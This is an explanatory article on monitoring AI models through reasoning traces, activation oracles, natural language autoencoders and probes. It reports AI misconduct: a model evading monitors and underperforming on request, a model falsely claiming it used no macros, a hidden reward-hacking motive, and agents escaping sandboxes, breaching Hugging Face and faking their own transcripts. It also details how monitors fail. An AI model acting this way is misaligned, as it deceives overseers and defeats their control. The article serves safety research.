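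A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this gain was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers to the health questions more often cited the patient's opinion. The rest came from Astra being worse at hiding things. In one task, both models hid confidential figures in a document, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image metadata. The monitor would lose this part of the gain if a model learned to hide things better. When the monitor saw both the reasoning and the actions, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

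Astra can also do much more with its reasoning switched off, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to write out the steps. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers, but the ability still matters because a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning can misbehave in more complicated ways without leaving a record.

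OpenAI then tried to make Astra evade its monitors. Telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning could be enough to make it write disproportionately less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. When told to, it could also underperform on tests without alerting monitors designed to catch that. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

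These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone asks it to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests it was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. But Astra's lower monitorability makes some of its favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

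### What makes reasoning less informative

Ordinary progress may be part of the cause. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In its November study, OpenAI found that models do more without written reasoning when the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) has lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and asks all leading companies to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done. Models with lower perplexity are also usually larger, so the correlation doesn't establish whether perplexity or size matters. Either way, the trend will be hard to avoid, because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity.

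Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This lets the model do more computation between one token and the next. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning, but that control is a different ability from working without written reasoning.

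Developers can also cause the problem by accident. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such training makes the reasoning much less useful for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and the company is still investigating why.

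Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, which asked developers to report changes like these. Tomek Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when Astra came out, also co-wrote it. The Stack quotes his view that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent, which is a strong reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes.

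### Asking a second model about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers take an activation from a conversation, put it in the oracle's prompt where a word would normally go, and train the oracle to answer a question whose answer they already know, such as what language the text is in. Afterwards they can ask questions that nobody knows the answer to, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

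The method has two weaknesses. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, so its answers are least tested on the questions where they most have to rely on it. The oracle can also use the question itself to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's reply on getting past electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but irrelevant theory about why people find the name "C4YOURSELF" memorable.

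### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need questions or known answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of dictionary items. In training, each round works like this:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations h for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale h to length 1.
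2. Give h to the *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, in place of a word in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the *reconstructor*, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. It never sees h, and has to produce a guess ĥ from the description alone.
4. Measure the *reconstruction loss*, |h − ĥ|².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this loss, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to small losses.

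Progress is measured by the *fraction of variance explained*. If h̄ is the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.50, while the NLA's average error is 0.15. The NLA then explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70% of the variance. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained explain between 60% and 80%.

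The verbalizer initially writes nonsense because it has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model reading each one would be thinking about. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the variance explained kept rising.

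The whole process takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%.

### What the descriptions uncovered in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but that doesn't seem to have caused the switch to Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned others.

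This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. They would have struggled to think of the right question for an activation oracle, because nobody knew beforehand that the model was inferring users' native languages.

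In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model wrote nothing about a grader.

The researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested, which can make good test results misleading. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra at one of its highest reasoning settings, the model wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Such a count can include only the suspicions a model writes down.

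Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader model check whether any token's description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

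A threshold of 5% needs some justification. If the grader wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 independent descriptions would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. The same procedure flagged very few ordinary conversations, which is reassuring. The researchers also checked 50 transcripts of coding work inside the company and found that the grader had flagged two, both about designing evaluations. With such a small sample, the true rate for this kind of work could be as high as about 14%. The 26% figure is well above that, but rates just above 5% are much less convincing.

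It is also unclear how much suspicion some of these descriptions express. On SWE-bench, they include remarks that the task is consistent with the benchmark's format, but a model could recognise a familiar type of coding problem without concluding that anyone is checking whether it behaves well. The description from a simulated blackmail scenario is more worrying because it calls the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

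Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether their measure changed when it should. They added or subtracted an activation direction associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

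### An audit without the training data

NLAs also helped in the auditing game where a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has a hidden motive to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. In earlier rounds, AI investigators succeeded only when they had some way to reach the data that had implanted this motive. In a real case, such data could be extremely rare or might not exist.

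The researchers trained the NLA only on general text and gave it to an investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA's description labelled this as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports that, without seeing the training data, investigators identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

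That is a clear improvement, but investigators still failed more than five times out of six. The NLA mainly helped them connect odd habits to the motive behind them, and they didn't find many more of the habits. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the planted knowledge even though its training text didn't. Developers could also start with a copy of their own model, but the description may then draw on information in the verbalizer's weights as well as on the activation.

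The result also depended on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Others read a layer two-thirds of the way through, and their output named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An investigator who tried only the later layer would have missed the motive and had no indication that a different layer would have helped.

### Invented details

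NLA descriptions often contain plainly false statements. In one test on a text about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the text never mentioned. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because those claims were true more often.

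Anyone can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading the text. But researchers want NLAs mainly for claims about what the model is thinking, and they have nothing to check those claims against. The error rates for those claims may be higher or lower than the ones above.

The measurements are also not calibrated. If an NLA detects awareness of testing in 20% of responses, this does not mean that the model is aware of being tested 20% of the time. The figure would change if the researchers looked at 100 tokens instead of 50. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, so it missed some instances. The numbers are more useful for comparing one test with another.

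### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

A description can be false even if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, because the reconstructor only needs to match each description to the right activation. Suppose a verbalizer writes "this text is about Rome" whenever the text is about dogs, and "this text is about Paris" whenever it is about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it will learn to turn "Rome" into the activation for dogs, and the loss will be as low as if the descriptions were true.

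In general, let R be the reconstructor, and let π be any rule that swaps each description for a different one without ever giving two the same replacement. A verbalizer that writes π(z) instead of z can be paired with a reconstructor R′ that first undoes the swap:

R′(π(z)) = R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

The rebuilt activation is the same, so the loss is too. The same cancellation occurs in a linear network when one layer's weights are multiplied by a matrix A and the next layer's by A⁻¹. The reconstruction loss therefore can't favour the true descriptions over the swapped ones. The warm start does favour them, and a training penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from that start.

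In August 2026, researchers showed how much this matters by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. For one NLA, they told Claude to write things that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

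| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Claims judged plausible at the start of reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. The training also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate than they were after the warm start.

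Training removes some kinds of falsehood. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's summaries with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help identify the activation it came from, so it wastes space in a short description. False claims that vary with the text can remain because they do help identify the activation.

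Part of the result may have a less troubling explanation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on those words. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary that covered the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. So a description could be wrong about almost everything else and still contain the few true words needed for reconstruction.

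The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for that model. Even the experiment's normal NLA had a much smaller share of true claims than the Opus 4.6 NLA, although it explained more of the variance, 70% against 61%. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to which of two NLAs to believe. The findings about Claude are more reliable than this might suggest, because other evidence supported most of them.

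### What independent checks add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and found that the reconstructor did almost as well. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was encoding hidden information in its choice of words. It doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description is still false after it is reworded or translated.

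They also removed individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

Experiments that change the target model's behaviour provide stronger evidence. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Adding anything derived from the word "mouse" might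 also make a model more likely to write that word.

A second experiment avoids that objection. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name a number for the model to repeat, so the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's answers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

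Other interpretability tools can also help check an NLA's descriptions. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the tool's result at the end.

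The language-switching case has the best support, because the description led the researchers to faulty training data that exists independently of any NLA. A tool that suggests ideas can be wrong quite often and still be worth using if the ideas are easy to check. Relying on a single unchecked description is much riskier, particularly for a claim about a model's intentions. We also can't tell from the published cases how many promising descriptions led to no finding.

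Even a correct description covers only what an activation contains at one point, not how the network computed that content or what later layers do with it. If we read in an NLA's description that two thermometer readings were far apart, we still wouldn't know whether the network had subtracted one from the other. So we can learn little from NLAs about changes in mechanism that leave the content of the activations much the same.

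The computation required is another limit. At 500 tokens for each activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to read. Some important information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a planted backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are not sure that an NLA would find information stored this way.

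## Monitoring a model in use

Before release, a team chooses its own test inputs, spends as long as it likes on each one and repeats anything that looks odd. Once the model is in use, other people choose the inputs, which arrive continuously.

A large service might handle 10 million prompts a day, and generating even one natural language autoencoder description per prompt could take 5 billion tokens a day. Delay is also a problem. A monitor that takes an hour to review a conversation can help a company close an abusive account, but that is too late to stop the user from reading an answer or an AI agent from deleting a file.

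At this volume, a fault that occurs once in a million prompts would occur about ten times a day, yet a test of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99% of the time. Prompts also change as users find new uses for the model, and developers replace the model every few months. A monitor built last spring may therefore be running on a different model and on kinds of prompts it was not designed for.

### Who can inspect what

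A customer who pays for access through an API sees their own prompts and the model's answers, and with some interfaces the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They don't see the weights, the activations or other customers' conversations. They can notice that the model has got worse at their own task, but they can't easily tell whether other customers have the same problem.

If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can read the activations and compare versions, though they still won't know how people use the model elsewhere. For closed models, Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations as a partial substitute. This could help detect a dangerous topic, since the topic is in the text. It is much weaker evidence about how the closed model handles the topic, because even models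 trained with the same recipe can end up with different mechanisms.

Outside auditors see only what the developer agrees to show them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

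Developers can in principle inspect any of a model's internal activations, but there are too many to store. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the residual stream at one layer holds 5,376 numbers for each token, or about 11 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. If each of 10 million daily prompts ran to 1,000 tokens, saving that one layer would take over 100 terabytes a day. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which signals to compute while the model runs, or save only the text and rerun the model on it later, provided somebody can still run that version.

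### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

A customer can check whether a model has changed without seeing inside it:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts with short answers, and include some on which the model is close to a tie, since small changes flip those answers first.
2. Send each prompt many times, at different hours and on different days, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
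3. Send the same set again later with the same settings.
4. Pool the old and new answers, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones did.

Suppose a model answered "A" to one question 60 times out of 200 last month and 90 times out of 200 today. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur about once in 500 comparisons. Several dozen questions like this make a sensitive test. A daily test needs a strict threshold, because a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

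A positive result shows that the answers changed, but not why. The company might have replaced the weights, compressed them, rewritten the standing instructions or changed how it randomly samples answers. Heavy traffic can also change some answers, so the second step spreads the prompts over different hours.

The customer also has to test the product they use. When users of Claude Code complained in spring 2026 that the model had got worse, the causes were in the software around it and didn't affect the API, so even a careful test through the API would have missed the problem. A fixed set of prompts also can't reveal a change that affects only other kinds of input, and passing a finite test never rules out rare failures.

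### Probes

To monitor 10 million prompts a day, a developer needs something very cheap. The usual choice is a linear probe. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one layer, the probe computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and raises an alarm if the score s reaches a threshold T. The multipliers w and the constant b come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. With just two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, a prompt that produces activations of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns that into a probability of 67%.

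Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to research in the 2010s, when linguists and computer scientists used them to test whether a layer's activations contained facts such as the length of a sentence. People can also use probes to monitor a model, and for this purpose the model doesn't need to rely on the information a probe finds, as long as the probe keeps finding it.

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed to answer. At one layer of the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe needs about 5,400 multiplications per token, while the model, which has 27 billion parameters, needs roughly 27 billion.

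### A good detector with mostly false alarms

Suppose 100 of the day's 10 million prompts are harmful. A probe detects 95% of harmful prompts and has a *false-positive rate* of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless ones. The probe then raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones:

100 × 0.95 = 95

9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person took three minutes over each, the company would need more than 600 people working eight-hour days to find 95 harmful prompts.

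This probe does well by the usual standard, *AUROC*, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts each followed a bell curve of the same width, this probe's AUROC would be about 0.998. The false alarms come from the *base rate*, the share of prompts that are harmful, which does not affect AUROC.

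One remedy is to raise the threshold. A false-positive rate of 0.001% would leave about 100 false alarms a day, but the probe would catch fewer harmful prompts. The company would also struggle to confirm such a low rate, since it would need about 300,000 harmless test prompts with no false alarms.

A second check on the flagged prompts often works better. If a language model cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, about 1,000 false alarms and 86 true ones would remain, which a small team could review. This assumes that the language model is accurate on the prompts the probe wrongly flagged. It may well flag the same harmless prompts, so the real gain could be smaller.

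### What Google DeepMind learned from Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because a criminal looking for a weakness in software and an engineer trying to fix it may ask almost the same question. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

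The best probes classified the requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They did better than the smaller Flash Lite.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j. Imagine a request in which 20 tokens score 5 and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so a probe with its threshold at zero raises an alarm. If the user pastes the same request into a document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.99, and the probe misses it.

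Training on long prompts could fix this, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results. Instead, they mostly changed how the probe combines its scores. One design, MultiMax, uses the highest token score rather than the average, so extra harmless text can't dilute the signal. But with any maximum, one misleading token can set off the alarm, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, about 10% of harmless 10,000-token documents would set off the alarm. The design they selected averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, so a single misleading token matters less.

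These designs improved results on long inputs even though the probes had trained only on shorter ones. Other unfamiliar inputs required varied training data as well as the right design. The probes did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked.

The other gain came from a *cascade* with two thresholds. The probe clears a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting performed better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

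The probe and the language model evidently make different mistakes, and the probe's scores are most reliable at the extremes. But the error bars are wide, and the error measure combines false alarms and missed attacks, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. A company that cared more about missed attacks might rank the methods differently.

Anthropic published a similar system in the same month. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Anthropic's probes use all the model's layers and classify the prompt together with the answer, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and classify the prompt alone. Anthropic's system targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it held up well when testers tried to get round it. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards)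 still succeeded more than 1% of the time whichever method the researchers used. Both systems monitor for misuse by people, and neither study tested whether a model might learn during training to hide its own misbehaviour from a probe.

### When the model changes under the probe

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one model's activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how probes perform when the model is updated and the probe is left unchanged. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts in open models with up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version of the model.

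In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At 10 million prompts a day, this would raise the number of false alarms from about 100,000 to 1.5 million a day. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

The table gives four of the 18. The second column averages the change over 1,000 random splits of the prompts, so the first row shows 17.4 rather than 15.

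| Update | False positives multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before | Harmful prompts caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
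| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The second row is the most worrying. The probe went from catching about three-quarters of harmful prompts to just over a third, and its false alarms almost disappeared. A team that watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement.

An update to a model can make a monitor's threshold fail without changing how the monitor ranks prompts. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones, and AUROC is 0.92. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the same threshold now flags about 15% of the harmless prompts.

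| | Before the update | After, with the old threshold | After, with the threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless prompts | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Average score, harmful prompts | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.63 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 37% | 83% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Every score rose by the same amount, so every harmful prompt that used to outscore a harmless one still does. AUROC depends only on those comparisons, so it stays the same. The threshold, however, did not rise with the scores. These invented figures are close to the real ones for the first Mistral update. Subtracting a constant from every score instead produces the pattern of the second update.

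The curves can also widen. If the harmless scores kept their average of 0 but their standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.3, the old threshold would flag 3.7% of them. Shire and Kim found that they needed both effects to model the change in the false-positive rate. A model that used the average and the spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73% for a model that used the average alone.

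The false-positive rate at least doubled, or fell by at least half, in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Most of those 11 updates turned a base model into a chat model, which a company wouldn't do to a product already in use. Eight of the 18 updates started from a model that already had chat training, and only two of those changed the rate that much. In one of the two, the move to Llama 3.1, the standard text at the start of the prompt changed along with the weights, so the new weights may not explain the whole effect. The chance that a routine update breaks a probe is therefore much lower than 11 in 18, but two in eight is still too many to ignore.

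The kind of training matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on data meant to make it safer. After 25 steps, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with one of the safety datasets. So an update intended to make a model refuse more harmful requests could disrupt the probe used to detect them.

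### What resetting the threshold repairs

A developer can check whether a probe's false-positive rate has changed after a model update without labelling new data, by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. Across many layers of the updated models, this count caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and it correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Comparing the two versions' activations is also a poor substitute. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the probe's false positives roughly tripled, even though the CKA similarity between the base models was at least 0.99 at every layer Shire and Kim checked.

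If the threshold no longer gives a 1% false-positive rate, the developer can choose a new one that flags 1% of the stored prompts. This repair brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report it. A single reset will usually be less exact. With 1,000 stored prompts, the new threshold depends on the ten that score highest, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The stored prompts also have to resemble what users currently send.

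Resetting the threshold corrects the number of false alarms, but you can't tell from it how much harm the probe misses, because harmless prompts don't show how harmful ones score. In the bell-curve example, suppose an update leaves the harmless scores alone and lowers the average harmful score from 2 to 1. The check on stored prompts still finds the intended 1% of false alarms, while detection falls from 37% to 9%. In the real repairs, detection didn't always return to its old level. For the first Mistral update, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

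To measure missed harm, the developer needs harmful examples, preferably a separate set for each kind of harm. They can keep a labelled set from before the update and run it through the new model, which would reveal the fall from 37% to 9%. But an old set won't represent new kinds of attack, and searching real traffic for missed cases is very inefficient. In the service with 100 harmful prompts a day and 95% detection, five harmful prompts a day are missed among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. Someone who checked 100,000 unflagged prompts by hand would find, on average, 0.05 harmful prompts.

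### What developers run

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors AI agents that work internally. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews what the probes flag, then an agent that investigates, then a further automated investigation, and finally people. The system works like the Gemini cascade but has more stages, and each stage uses more resources per case than the last and handles fewer cases. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its current traffic.

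Anthropic has added a different kind of low-compute monitor for misuse by customers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's answers. Claude then outputs the type of harm (if any), a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to process the short instruction and generate a few more tokens.

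On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. Since June it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This second result is more impressive, because measuring agreement with another classifier doesn't reveal harms that both miss. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. But each new model will also distinguish harmful from harmless conversations differently, so the company presumably has to re-measure the false-positive rate after every release, just as it would with a probe.

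Self-assessment suits cases where the user is the problem. It is less reassuring when the model might be the problem, because a deceptive model would be assessing its own conversation. For those cases, developers mostly have a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on new models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

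Methods that read activations could make up for some of this loss. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In October, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on high-stakes settings and found problems with the rest of the defence. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's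 methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This difference is a strong argument for giving auditors more access than the public has.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry uses the published reports by OpenAI and METR to ask what information the investigators had.

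Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what AI agents had written, including their reasoning. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes. These were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

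The investigators couldn't check the transcripts against the main model involved, an internal research model, because they couldn't send it prompts. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. As far as the reports show, nobody examined what the model had computed, during the incident or afterwards.

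According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. If that is right, an existing monitor could have prevented the harm without better interpretability. However, this is OpenAI's own estimate, and it concerns agents that had written down much of their reasoning.

Henry, who develops probes, concludes that the model was "unread, not unreadable". The claim that it was unread is well supported, but the claim that it was readable is less certain. Seven months earlier, the Google DeepMind interpretability team had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complicated environments, which closely describes this case. Henry concedes this, and also that probes can detect a concept without showing what the model will do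 with it.

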